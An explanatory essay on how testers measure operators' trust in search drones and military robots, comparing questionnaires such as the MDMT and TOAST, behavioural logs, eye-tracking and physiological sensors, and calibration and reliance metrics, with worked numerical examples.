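Razin and Alexander distinguish three types of trust for military testers. Capability-based trust is the expectation that the machine can competently do what the operator wants. Structural trust, or integrity, is the expectation that it will follow norms, laws and ethics that fit the operator's values. Regulations and industry standards directly shape structural trust. Affective trust, or benevolence, is the expectation that the machine supports or shares the goal the operator has handed over to it, and sometimes that it will look after the operator's welfare more generally.

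In Razin and Alexander's account, all three types of trust depend on the operator's mental model of the machine, and understanding is not a separate type. Operators build this model from experience, training, the maker's reputation and similar machines they have known. This arrangement is neater than TOAST's. It accounts for the operator who understands a useless drone perfectly, since a good mental model can lead to low trust as easily as high trust. But testers have to measure the mental model separately.

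### The MDMT

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is the best-known attempt to include integrity and goodwill in a questionnaire about trust in machines. Malle and Ullman began work on it in 2017, expecting to find two kinds of trust: trust that an agent can complete a task, and trust that it will not put you at risk. In a study published in 2018, they asked people to place each of 62 words and phrases somewhere between the two. The answers fell into four groups instead, which Malle and Ullman labelled capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. In a further study, people sorted 32 attributes and five unrelated words into five bins, one for each of the four traits and one for everything else. Between 51 and 88 percent of people agreed on where the best items in each bin belonged.

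The first version, in 2019, had four items for each group. Ullman then suspected that goodwill was missing, and asked 92 people to sort 41 terms into two to six unlabelled groups. Three-quarters of them made at least four groups, although two would have been less work. The most common names they gave their groups were competent, dependable, moral, honest and caring. The second version, from 2020, therefore has five dimensions and 20 items. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), which used it with a 58-centimetre humanoid robot, lists them in full. The right-hand column below gives an invented complaint about a search drone for each dimension.

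| Dimension | Items | A complaint that would lower the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent | It finds people one day and misses them the next |
| Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous | It can't tell a person from a large dog |
| Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity | It keeps film of people inside their homes |
| Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid | It lists a building as searched after skipping two floors |
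| Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill | It saves its battery when I need it to stay |

Malle and Ullman group the reliable and competent items under performance trust and the other three under moral trust. The word "transparent" can mislead readers of the results. In military writing about AI, it usually means that people can see how a system works, but in the MDMT it means something like "frank". An operator could find a drone frank without understanding its software.

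Malle and Ullman started from ordinary words, as Jian and colleagues did for the TIAS, but reached a different conclusion about how many dimensions trust has. This is partly because the researchers asked different questions. Jian and colleagues had students rate words for trust and distrust, which encourages people to place everything on a line between the two. Malle and Ullman asked which words belong together, which encourages people to make groups. Ullman had also deliberately added kindness words to the study, so it is not very surprising that they formed a group.

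Sorting words also differs from judging a machine. Malle and Ullman acknowledge that people may make finer distinctions among words than when rating a given robot, and they call for more validation. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) points out that they tested the first version of their measure by having people read a sentence about a robot's behaviour, rate the robot, read something new about it and rate it again, and that they validated the second version similarly. A measure that works with sentences may not work when a robot is physically present.

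*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes a small experiment at the University of Southern Denmark in which people interacted in person with a humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall, controlled by a hidden operator. Participants filled in the MDMT after each of five stages, and in one stage the robot deliberately did something to lose their trust. Moral trust then fell significantly compared with the first stage (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). The MDMT is meant to detect this sort of pattern. A builder who saw only a lower total score might have looked for a mechanical fault. But technical problems forced the researchers to discard ten of their 24 participants. With only 14 left, performance trust could also have fallen despite the p-value of 0.07, and the two p-values don't show that one kind of trust fell further than the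 other.

The MDMT has an unusual "does not fit" option next to every item, which helps with machines that people don't think of in moral terms. An operator who thinks it silly to call a drone "kind" can tick this option instead of picking a number. Without it, the operator would have to give a low rating, which would look like distrust, or a middling one, which would mean nothing. Malle and Ullman report that people tick the option more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items.

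The "does not fit" option creates a problem when testers compare averages. Suppose that 34 of 40 operators tick it for all the benevolence items. The benevolence average then comes from the other six, who are probably the most inclined to see the drone as a sort of person. If another drone talks, and 30 operators rate its benevolence, the tester can't compare the two averages, because different kinds of people produced them. The tester should report how many operators ticked the option next to every average. That number also shows whether operators regard the machine as something that could have good or bad intentions.

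Testers can also leave out whole dimensions. Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance items may be enough for a self-driving car, while a robot that talks with people may need the moral ones. But people trusted a self-driving car less when McGrath and colleagues described it as lacking integrity, so the moral items may matter for cars too. For repeated use, Malle and Ullman recommend a ten-item form with two items for each dimension, because people who see the same 20 items repeatedly start to answer without thinking.

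Although these schemes overlap, they do not divide trust in the same places:

| What the operator may doubt | Lee and See | TOAST | MDMT | Razin and Alexander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether it does the job well | Performance | Performance | Reliable, competent | Capability |
| Whether I know how it works | Process | Understanding | Not covered | Part of the mental model |
| Whether it keeps to rules I accept | Partly process | Not covered | Ethical, transparent | Structural |
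| Whether it serves my goals | Purpose | One performance item | Benevolent | Affective |

Testers cannot use the MDMT to find out whether operators understand a drone, or TOAST to investigate concerns about the rules of engagement.

### Can a drone be kind?

TOAST's developers deliberately left out integrity and goodwill. In a lecture on the scale, listed in *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting* (2019), one of them complained that existing scales treat systems too much like people and attribute intent to quite simple decision processes. Operators disliked answering such questions, and data quality suffered.

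A sergeant who has spent the day with a mine-detecting robot, and then has to rate how considerate it is, may conclude that the questionnaire was written by someone unfamiliar with the robot. The sergeant may then rush through the remaining items, including the ones about reliability that the tester needed. The same complaint applies to the TIAS, which includes statements about deception and integrity. If supporters of a single score reject the MDMT for this reason, they must also give up the TIAS, their own most popular questionnaire, though they could keep its three-item short form.

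It can also be unclear whom the operator is rating. Lee and See note that automation carries its designers' intentions and has none of its own. Anyone who called McGrath and colleagues' phone-plan assistant insincere over its hidden sponsorship would really be accusing the company. That is useful to know, but the tester might get a clearer answer by asking about the company.

The case for keeping such items gets stronger as machines take on work that involves other people's goals. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee that reviewed research for the US military, warns against assuming that everyone in a team shares the same goal. The committee argues that in fast-changing operations, people may distrust an AI system that is performing well, because its actions are based on more information than they have and seem to conflict with their goals.

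For example, a planning system that shares six drones among four rescue teams might take a drone from one team because another has found a school. If the first team knows only that its drone has gone, its members may think the planner isn't on their side, even if they don't think it incompetent or hard to understand. On TOAST this would probably show up as a low rating for "The system helps me achieve my goals", which counts towards performance, and the builders might look for a fault in a planner that did what it should. An item about goodwill would have pointed them to the actual problem, that nobody told the team about the school.

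People make similar judgments about the intentions of a machine that advises them, because advice can serve the adviser, and of one that negotiates for them, because it may give away something they wanted to keep. If operators act as though a machine has intentions, their opinion of those intentions will affect how they use it, so whether it actually has them matters little to the tester.

The objection seems stronger against the MDMT's vocabulary than against its dimensions. An operator who refuses to call a drone principled may still have a firm view on whether it will stay out of a no-fly zone when a target is on the other side. Razin and Alexander's definitions don't rely on human traits, and a tester could turn them into statements such as "The system keeps to the rules of engagement" and "The system puts the mission I was given first". These statements would be hard to dismiss as silly,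 but they are untested and would need the same validation as any new questionnaire.

The US Army has tried a questionnaire that treats the machine as a possible teammate without asking whether it is benevolent. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) considered existing questionnaires, including TOAST and the TIAS, too general for weapons in battle. With advice from soldiers at West Point, they wrote questions in which soldiers choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier they would otherwise depend on, and explain each choice. The questions cover particular acts, such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding fire on one's own side. The work hasn't yet produced a dependable scale. From a factor analysis, the researchers concluded that the first version may not measure trust clearly, which they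 attributed partly to confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once.

### Trust in the machine, the people and the team

All these questionnaires measure one person's trust in one machine. Real teams are usually larger, and their members also have opinions about each other. If a pilot supervises the drone in Wojton and colleagues' example of the collapsed building, the medic has at least four things to trust: the drone, the ground robot that brings out survivors, the pilot, and the team as a whole.

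Trust in the team can be higher or lower than the average of trust in its members. The medic may think the drone performs poorly but still trust the team, because the pilot checks every alert before the robot moves. Or the medic may trust the pilot and both machines, but expect the team to fail when there are more survivors than the robot can carry in time. A low score for the team alongside high scores for all its members suggests a problem with how they work together, which a tester who asked only about the drone would miss.

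The medic may also have formed an opinion of the drone without using it. The National Academies committee stresses that trust spreads through reputation and gossip, and that machines affect people who don't operate them. If the pilot complains about the drone, the medic's later rating may partly reflect the pilot's opinion. Testers who treat the two ratings as independent evidence would then count that opinion twice. Trust between teams is harder still, because each team has to judge what the other's AI system can do and how it affects the people working with it.

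Measuring all of this soon becomes impractical as teams grow. The pilot and the medic each rate three teammates and the team, which makes eight ratings in total, or 72 answers if each rating uses nine statements. Ten people working with five machines would have to make 150 ratings and give 1,350 answers. With a team that size, a tester will probably have to ask a single question about each member and the team, and save the longer questionnaires for whichever machine gets the worst ratings.

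## The case for measuring behaviour and bodily signals

A tester can learn much about operators without asking them anything. A search drone's software can record every command it receives, and sensors can measure the operator's eye movements, heartbeat, sweat and brain activity. Researchers who favour such data argue that questionnaires interrupt the work, miss changes during a mission, and record only what people know about themselves and are willing to say.

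Rating a drone takes an operator's attention away from watching it, so Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, consider surveys unsuitable for real missions. A survey given after the mission avoids this problem but may miss brief changes in trust. If the drone loses its signal in the fifth minute, for example, the operator may distrust it for ten minutes and then forget the episode. Heron and Lau (2026), who had people solve puzzles with a talking robot in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that questionnaires given afterwards offer little insight into how people lose and regain trust. Asking more often helps only partly. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023), even repeated surveys can't always catch someone's reaction to an unexpected event.

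Operators may also give misleading answers. A junior operator may not want to criticise a drone that the commander chose. Another may sincerely report complete trust but still open every image the drone sends, a habit that would appear in a log but might not show up in a questionnaire.

### Computing trust from a log

Suppose that an operator and a drone search 20 buildings in 30 minutes. The operator can fly the drone by hand or let it fly itself, and the drone sends an alert with an image when it detects a person. A tester could compute these measures from the invented results:

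| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation | Buildings left to the drone / all buildings | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Takeovers | Times the operator took control / hours of automatic flight | 4 / 0.4 = 10 per hour |
| Response time | Median time from an alert to a decision (3, 4, 6, 9 and 20 seconds) | 6 seconds |
| Checking | Alerts whose image the operator opened before deciding / all alerts | 2 / 5 = 40% |
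| Gaze | Minutes spent looking at the drone's video / all minutes | 6 / 30 = 20% |

The software's log can supply delegation, takeovers, checking and response time, while gaze needs an eye tracker. Researchers usually take more delegation, fewer takeovers and less checking as signs of trust. Response time is harder to interpret, because a three-second response could come from an operator who trusts an alert and accepts it or one who distrusts it and dismisses it. Testers should therefore calculate response time separately for accepted and dismissed alerts. Takeovers also need to be interpreted in context, because an operator who takes control just before a drone hits a wall may still trust it in open air.

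How often an operator agrees with the machine can be a misleading measure of trust. An operator who opens all five images, sees a person in each and confirms all five alerts has agreed with the drone every time but has not had to trust it. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, treat accepting a recommendation unread as a sign of high trust, opening it first as a sign of moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread as a sign of very low trust. They don't count decisions made after opening it, because by then people are judging the evidence and no longer have to trust the machine.

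### Alarms and silence

People who trust a smoke detector leave the building when it goes off and stay where they are when it is silent. Researchers usually call the first behaviour compliance and the second reliance, but both are ways of relying on the machine, so "alarm-following" and "passive reliance" are clearer names.

False alarms and misses give operators different reasons for doubt. For example, two drones might each search 100 buildings, 50 of which have someone inside, and each be right about 70. One drone's 30 errors could all be false alarms, while the other's could all be misses.

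| | Drone with false alarms | Drone with misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct alerts | 50 | 20 |
| False alerts | 30 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 20 | 50 |
| Missed people | 0 | 30 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50 / 80 = 62.5% | 20 / 20 = 100% |
| Share of silences that are correct | 20 / 20 = 100% | 50 / 80 = 62.5% |

An operator who knows these figures would check the first drone's alerts but ignore the buildings where it raises none. With the second drone, the operator would act on every alert at once and send someone to search the buildings without alerts. A tester who combined the responses to alerts and to missing alerts into one rate of use might conclude that the operator treats the two drones alike.

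Real operators show some of this pattern. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) reports a NASA-supported experiment that compared a perfect aid with aids that were right 70 percent of the time. False alarms reduced alarm-following more than misses did, while misses had the larger effect on passive reliance. But both kinds of error lowered trust scores on the questionnaires in much the same way. Designers could therefore learn something about the fault from operators' behaviour that they could not learn from the trust scores.

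The same experiment also gives a reason for caution about using behaviour as a stand-in for trust. Reported trust helped explain why errors reduced alarm-following, but not why they reduced passive reliance. One possible reason is that people who do nothing while an alarm is silent may trust it, or may be busy with something else. Yamani also acknowledges that an error rate of about 30 percent is unrealistically high. With a more reliable machine, a tester might see no false alarms in a whole afternoon, and would have little data to compute either rate.

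### Where operators look

Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, tested whether people watch a machine less when they trust it more. They combined three experiments that had measured both eye movements and trust. People who reported more trust in the automation's performance looked less often at the task it was handling. The researchers found no such relationship for trust in the automation's process or purpose.

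This result is plausible, since people look at a machine mainly to see whether it is doing its job. Someone who worries that a drone was designed for hillsides won't learn much about that by watching the screen. But there were only three experiments, and failing to find a correlation for process and purpose doesn't show that the correlation is zero, or even that it is weaker than the one for performance.

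Higher trust can also go with more looking. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, 34 people used a simulated car that drove itself some of the time, and those who trusted it more looked at the in-car displays more often and for longer. The two results needn't conflict, because people look at screens for different reasons. They may watch one to catch the machine's mistakes and another because they find its information useful, or because the car is driving and they have time to spare. Testers need to establish what operators use a part of the screen for before treating less looking at it as a sign of more trust.

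### The Continuous Online Numerical Score

Some researchers try to record the operator's own opinion without the long pause for a questionnaire. The Continuous Online Numerical Score is a single trust rating from 1 to 5 that stays on the screen throughout a simulated mission. The operator presses one key to raise it by a point, another to lower it and a third to confirm it. A prompt flashes 30 seconds after each report, but operators can change the rating at any time. The tester can then match each action to the operator's most recent rating.

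Hartzler and colleagues tried the score with 28 people, 11 of whom had served in the military. Participants used simulated drones to find tornado survivors in Houston and bring them supplies, in four 12-minute missions. The software suggested flight paths and switched between good and poor suggestions every three minutes without warning. Poor suggestions might send a drone into smoke or out of the search area.

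Ratings averaged 2.98 in the opening minutes of missions that began with good suggestions and 2.66 in those that began with poor ones, which is reasonable evidence that the ratings respond to the quality of the machine's advice. They were also related, though not strongly, to whether people accepted, checked or rejected suggestions. But people opened 81 percent of the suggestions, so most revealed little about trust. People accepted or rejected only 119 sets of suggestions without reading them. They rejected 96 of these, so the evidence on unquestioning acceptance comes from just 23 cases.

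The prompts were less convenient than the designers had hoped. Participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them aloud, which Hartzler and colleagues concede may have added to the workload. For use in the field, they suggest a simpler choice between trust and no trust.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, look for a way to ask less often. In simplified form, their model predicts the next rating from the current one and the machine's latest performance:

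next trust = a × current trust + b × performance + c

The model uses one set of values for a, b and c when the machine does well and another when it does badly, because people may lose trust faster than they gain it. The researchers fitted it to 51 people who supervised simulated search robots, first for each person, then for groups of similar people and then for everyone together. They suggest that the group version could track an operator's trust with very few questions. But that version relies on how similar people react to the robots' performance, so if the operator was looking away when the robots failed, it would estimate a loss of trust that never happened.

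### What the eye tracker added

The 2023 paper compared the score only with behaviour, although participants also wore a wristband and sat in front of an eye tracker. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, then analysed the eye data from 22 of them, leaving out six whose ratings varied too little. They sorted each person's ratings into high and low and mapped where the person looked in the 30 seconds before each rating. Gaze was more scattered before low ratings, which fits the idea that wary operators check more of the screen. A pupil-based index of mental effort was not significantly related to trust.

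Gibbs and colleagues also trained programs to tell low trust from high trust using these maps. The best one was right 76 percent of the time. It caught every case of low trust (a recall of 1.00), but only 76 percent of the cases it labelled as low really were (a precision of 0.76). Together, these three figures mean that it hardly ever answered "high trust". A program that always answered "low trust" without using the maps would have done just as well, so the results don't support the researchers' view that the 76 percent accuracy is a sign that gaze can reveal trust.

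### Estimating trust from the body

Because bodily signals don't directly show trust, researchers record them while people use a machine and repeatedly rate their trust in it, then look for a formula that predicts the ratings from the signals. If the formula also works on data that wasn't used to build it, testers might later use it without asking for ratings.

Rindfuss and colleagues used more kinds of sensor than most studies. Twelve people worked with a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. They could accept its conclusions or open the images and check. Each person came in on four days and used a different version of the system each day. Each version was right either 67 or 84 percent of the time and gave explanations in either terse or natural language. Every 45 seconds the task paused and the person moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system.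 Each six-minute trial produced eight ratings, and each person did six trials a day, for a total of 2,304 observations.

The sensors recorded the heart's electrical activity, breathing, sweat on the fingers, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. The researchers compared most of these signals with each person's resting level, since a heart rate of 80 may be normal for one person at rest but a sign of tension in another. They added answers to personality questionnaires and measures from the log, such as the share of conclusions that people checked. They then used a statistical method called LASSO to narrow about 680 measures to the most useful 320, on average, and a linear regression to give each remaining measure a weight.

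To test the formula, the researchers held back one of the six trials from every session and predicted its ratings. They summarised the result with a score called Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the ratings and their average)

A perfect formula scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The mean score was 0.64 over ten random choices of which trials to hold back. The typical error was about 13 points on a slider from 0 to 100. Together, these two figures imply that always guessing the average would have missed by about 21 points.

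This is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the sensors can measure a new person's trust. The formula predicted each trial after being fitted to the other five trials in the same session, which is 30 minutes of the same person using the same version of the system on the same day. Some participants gave high ratings throughout and others gave low ones, so the formula could score well partly by identifying the participant. Their ages and personality scores would make this much easier, since there were only 12 of them. One of the candidate measures was a question about how much people had relied on the system, so the test wasn't based purely on observation.

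In a harder test, researchers build the formula from all participants but one, predict that person's ratings, and repeat this for each participant. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) used this method with people reading health advice, and notes that formulas based on signals such as heart rate and sweat are known to transfer poorly to new people. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions get worse when they leave out a whole person, and they leave work on new participants to future studies. The gaze programs of Gibbs and colleagues also did poorly across people.

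Newer work has still not taken this step. In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) recorded only the brain's electrical activity while ten people did a similar satellite task. Their model treats trust as carrying over from one moment to the next, and its estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.60 on average, compared with 0.36 for a model that treated each moment separately. But they built and tested a separate model for each person. The models also used brain activity from later in a trial to estimate trust earlier in that trial, which would be impossible during a live mission.

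For now, a tester who wants to use such a model must first collect ratings from every operator. Doing this in a training session would keep questions out of the mission, but the ratings would still have the other weaknesses of questionnaires. If a junior operator politely overrates the drone during training, the formula will reproduce the polite rating. Qin and colleagues themselves caution that slider ratings are not an objective measure of trust.

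Bodily signals may still be useful as an early warning. In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), facial images and sweat predicted trust better when recorded three to six seconds before a decision than in the last three seconds. A log can't give that warning, because it contains nothing until the operator acts. The equipment is the main practical obstacle. Rindfuss and colleagues consider it unrealistic for operators to wear all six sensors at work, and hope that one or two will eventually be enough.

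### Workload, boredom and orders

Critics object that all these measures are affected by many things besides trust. An operator may stop checking a drone's alerts because three other drones need attention, because nothing has happened for an hour, or because the commander has ordered everyone to hurry. Patriot soldiers had good reason to distrust their interface but used it because they had no choice. An operator's heart may pound because of distrust or because of recent exercise.

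An experiment with a robot arm shows how easily workload can be confused with trust. Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PPTP*, had 30 people take turns with the robot to stack ten blocks. In the easiest task people could see the blocks directly, while in the hardest they had to work from inverted camera pictures. A program that combined heart, sweat and muscle signals with a measure of how well the stack was going identified three levels of reported trust with 81 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the stack measure alone. But reported trust and mental workload both rose from the easiest task to the hardest, so the program may have detected strain instead of trust.

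Rindfuss and colleagues try to reduce the problem by adding brain signals to less specific ones such as heart rate, and by including the trial number in their formula to account for practice and boredom. Neither step fully solves it. The trial number can correct for the average effect of boredom, but not for one person's boredom on a particular day. Brain signals also change with workload, and Qin and colleagues note that some of the frequencies their model depends on are associated with attention and mental effort.

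A better approach is to vary the workload and the machine's quality separately. Hartzler and colleagues gave people either four or eight drones, with good and poor suggestions in both cases. The number of drones did not significantly affect trust ratings or how people responded to suggestions. This suggests that workload drove neither, but the test was mild, because people reported only slightly more effort with eight drones (57 out of 100, compared with 51).

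Behaviour also reflects trust only when the workload is at the right level. Operators with plenty of time will check even a machine they trust, because checking doesn't take time from their other tasks. Hartzler and colleagues think this is why their participants opened so many suggestions. When operators have far too much to do, they will accept advice even from a machine they distrust. Trust makes the most difference between these extremes, when operators can check some alerts but have to neglect something else to do it. A tester could find that level in a pilot test by adding tasks until operators can no longer check everything.

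Supporters of behavioural measures can also reply that behaviour matters whatever its cause. If operators stop opening images when they have eight drones to watch, they will pass on the drones' mistakes, whether they stopped out of trust or haste. This is a good reason to record checking in every test, but it doesn't show that checking measures trust. The cause still matters when the tester has to recommend a remedy, because operators who trust the drones too much need to see examples of the drones' mistakes, while those who are short of time need fewer drones. Asking the operators may be the quickest way to find out the cause.

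## The case for measuring whether trust fits the machine's ability

Suppose a search drone's operators give it an average trust score of 6 out of 7. That score suggests well-placed trust if the drone finds nearly everyone, but too much trust if it misses a third of the people in smoky buildings. Researchers who care most about calibration argue that testers must measure the machine's trustworthiness alongside the operators' trust, whether they measure trust with a questionnaire, a log or a sensor. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". Nearly twenty years later, *Trust in automated vehicles* criticised some researchers for still trying to maximise trust whatever the technology.

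Questionnaire answers alone can't show whether people's trust fits a machine's ability. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys from 2023 to 2025, in which 938 people watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or payments and then described their trust. It classes "I trust it moderately" and "I mostly trust it" as healthy answers, and "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible over-trust. But the researchers didn't measure how well either system worked, so they can't tell whether anyone's trust fitted it, since even moderate trust is too much if a system is useless.

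### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Besides calibration, the match between trust and ability, Lee and See consider resolution and specificity. Resolution is how far trust changes when ability changes. Specificity is how closely operators tie their trust to a particular function of the machine, or to a particular moment or situation.

To calculate a gap, a tester needs trust and ability on the same scale. One way is to ask operators what percentage of the machine's outputs they expect to be right, and compare this with the percentage that are. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for AI systems, uses a simple formula:

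gap = trust − trustworthiness

Operators over-trust a machine when their trust exceeds its ability by more than a tolerance the designer chooses, and under-trust it when their trust falls short of its ability by more than that tolerance. Riskier uses call for a smaller tolerance.

For example, a machine might be right 95 percent of the time by day and 65 percent by night. Three operators estimate its accuracy in each condition, and they use it equally often in both:

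| Operator | Estimate by day | Estimate by night | Average gap | Average size of gap | Change from day to night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 15 points | 0 |
| B | 85% | 55% | −10 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| C | 90% | 70% | 0 | 5 points | 20 points |

A under-trusts the machine by 15 points by day and over-trusts it by 15 points at night. A tester who asked A one general question would find perfect calibration, because these errors cancel out and the machine is right 80 percent of the time overall. A may waste time checking good outputs by day and accept bad ones at night, and needs to learn that the machine is less accurate in the dark. B has excellent resolution, because B's estimate falls by the same 30 points as the machine's accuracy, but the estimate is 10 points too low in both conditions. B should see the machine's record. C slightly underestimates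 the difference in the machine's accuracy between day and night.

A's average of 80 percent is correct only because half the missions take place by day and half by night. If nine in ten took place by day, the machine would be right 92 percent of the time, and A's answer would be 12 points too low.

A's trust also lacks specificity because A doesn't connect it to the situation. Operators can also fail to distinguish between functions or between individual machines. Lee and See cite experiments from 1992 and 1996 in which a fault in one automatic controller lowered people's trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, found less specificity in a US Air Force project that ran from 2015 to 2019, in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students,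 one drone was right only 70 percent of the time and the other three were always right. Without information about accuracy, these students trusted all four drones about equally. Those who knew each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer rated the poor drone lower, though this didn't clearly improve their performance. Shaw suggests that operators might distinguish between drones more readily if the drones were of different types.

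A percentage records only what an operator believes about the machine, and belief is just one part of trust. An operator may know that a drone is right 95 percent of the time and still feel uneasy about relying on it.

An operator's trust can also match the machine's ability by coincidence. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as calibrated when the machine's trustworthiness causes it. An operator who says 80 because it sounds reasonable doesn't meet that condition, even if 80 is correct. Testers can check by changing the machine's ability and seeing whether trust changes with it. The paper also points out that researchers measure calibrated trust in much the same way as appropriate reliance, often by counting how many outputs people accept.

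### Counting right and wrong acceptances

In the usual definition, people rely on a machine appropriately when they accept its right outputs and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Here are invented counts for two operators who each make 100 decisions with a machine that is right 80 times:

| | Operator D | Operator E |
| --- | --- | --- |
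| Right outputs accepted | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 | 16 |
| Right outputs rejected | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Rate of wrongly accepting | 8 / 20 = 40% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Rate of wrongly rejecting | 8 / 80 = 10% | 16 / 80 = 20% |

Both operators accept 80 outputs, the same number that the machine gets right, so a tester who compared only these totals would call both perfectly calibrated. But D makes more correct decisions, because D can tell right outputs from wrong ones to some extent. E accepts 80 percent of the right outputs and 80 percent of the wrong ones, and could have done as well by rejecting every fifth output without looking at it.

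The rate of wrongly accepting is measured over only the machine's wrong outputs, which can be few. A machine that is right 95 percent of the time makes only five mistakes in 100 decisions, so accepting one more of them would raise the rate by 20 percentage points.

D may have accepted many right outputs after independently reaching the same answer, a limitation of any rate of agreement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used only the simple counts, ten also considered what people had decided before they saw the machine's advice, and two looked at whether the machine's influence helped or harmed the decision.

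If D first judged each case alone, the tester could calculate two further rates, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses to describe appropriate reliance:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of D's own mistakes that D corrected after seeing right advice. Suppose that D had already reached the right answer in 60 of the 80 cases where the machine was right. In the other 20, D switched to the machine's answer 12 times, for a rate of 12 / 20, or 60 percent.
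- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of D's own right answers that D kept despite wrong advice. Suppose that D was initially right in 15 of the 20 cases where the machine was wrong, and kept that answer 12 times. The rate is 12 / 15, or 80 percent.

These figures are more informative than D's 72 correct acceptances, 60 of which required no reliance. But obtaining them requires D to make every decision twice, which is workable with images in a laboratory but unrealistic for a Patriot crew with one minute to act.

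Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition. For example, a machine might be right 95 times in 100 where an operator alone would be right 80 times, with images that give no clue to which outputs are wrong. The operator's best policy is then to accept every output. But by the usual definition, accepting all five wrong outputs is an over-reliance rate of 100 percent.

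They argue that the definition doesn't separate following the machine too often or too rarely from following it on the wrong occasions. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and measure the loss from each kind of error. An operator who accepted everything in the example would lose nothing by this standard. The objection is sound, but the simple counts are still a fair measure when operators had some way of noticing the mistakes, such as an image that clearly showed an empty room.

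### When to hand over a decision

Accuracy alone doesn't settle whether an operator should let a machine decide, because some mistakes are worse than others. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a rule for choosing between a person and a machine for detecting failures. The same reasoning applies to finding survivors. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of each search is:

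cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the chance that someone is in the building. The tester calculates the loss if the person does the task and the loss if the machine does it. Handing the task over is rational if the loss is lower with the machine.

Suppose one building in ten has someone inside. Missing a person counts as a loss of 100 units, and a false alarm, which wastes a team's time, counts as a loss of 5. The drone misses 5 percent of people and raises a false alarm in 20 percent of empty buildings. A human searcher misses 20 percent of people and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of empty buildings.

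| | Drone | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost from misses | 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.20 × 100 = 2.0 |
| Cost from false alarms | 0.9 × 0.20 × 5 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.2 |
| Total | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 81.5% | 93.5% |

The team should use the drone even though the human is right far more often, because the drone makes fewer of the mistakes that matter most. If the buildings were unstable and the penalty for a false alarm were 20 units, the drone's total would rise to 4.1 and the human's to 2.9, and the human should decide. The two totals are equal when the penalty is about 11 units. The drone's trustworthiness for the job therefore changes with the danger to the rescue team, even though its error rates stay the same.

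The rule also requires knowing the person's error rates, and people can be poor judges of their own ability. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed just as well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. They overrode the system in 30.5 percent of cases, and it had been right in about two-thirds of those, which is another reason for caution about overruling machines.

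Operators can trust a machine with some decisions and not others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when a person should hand decisions to an AI system whose goals differ from their own. It concludes that handing over every decision is rational only if the person has complete confidence in the system's beliefs and the two sets of goals match almost perfectly. With a moderate mismatch, a person can still rationally hand over particular kinds of decision if the system is accurate enough or can do things that the person can't. An operator might let a drone choose its own route through empty streets but not decide which survivor gets help first.

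### When nobody knows how good the machine is

Critics can fairly ask how a tester can compare trust with the machine's ability when nobody knows that ability. Researchers decide how often the machine will be wrong in a laboratory, but in the field, if a drone reports a building as empty and everyone moves on, nobody may ever learn whether it was right.

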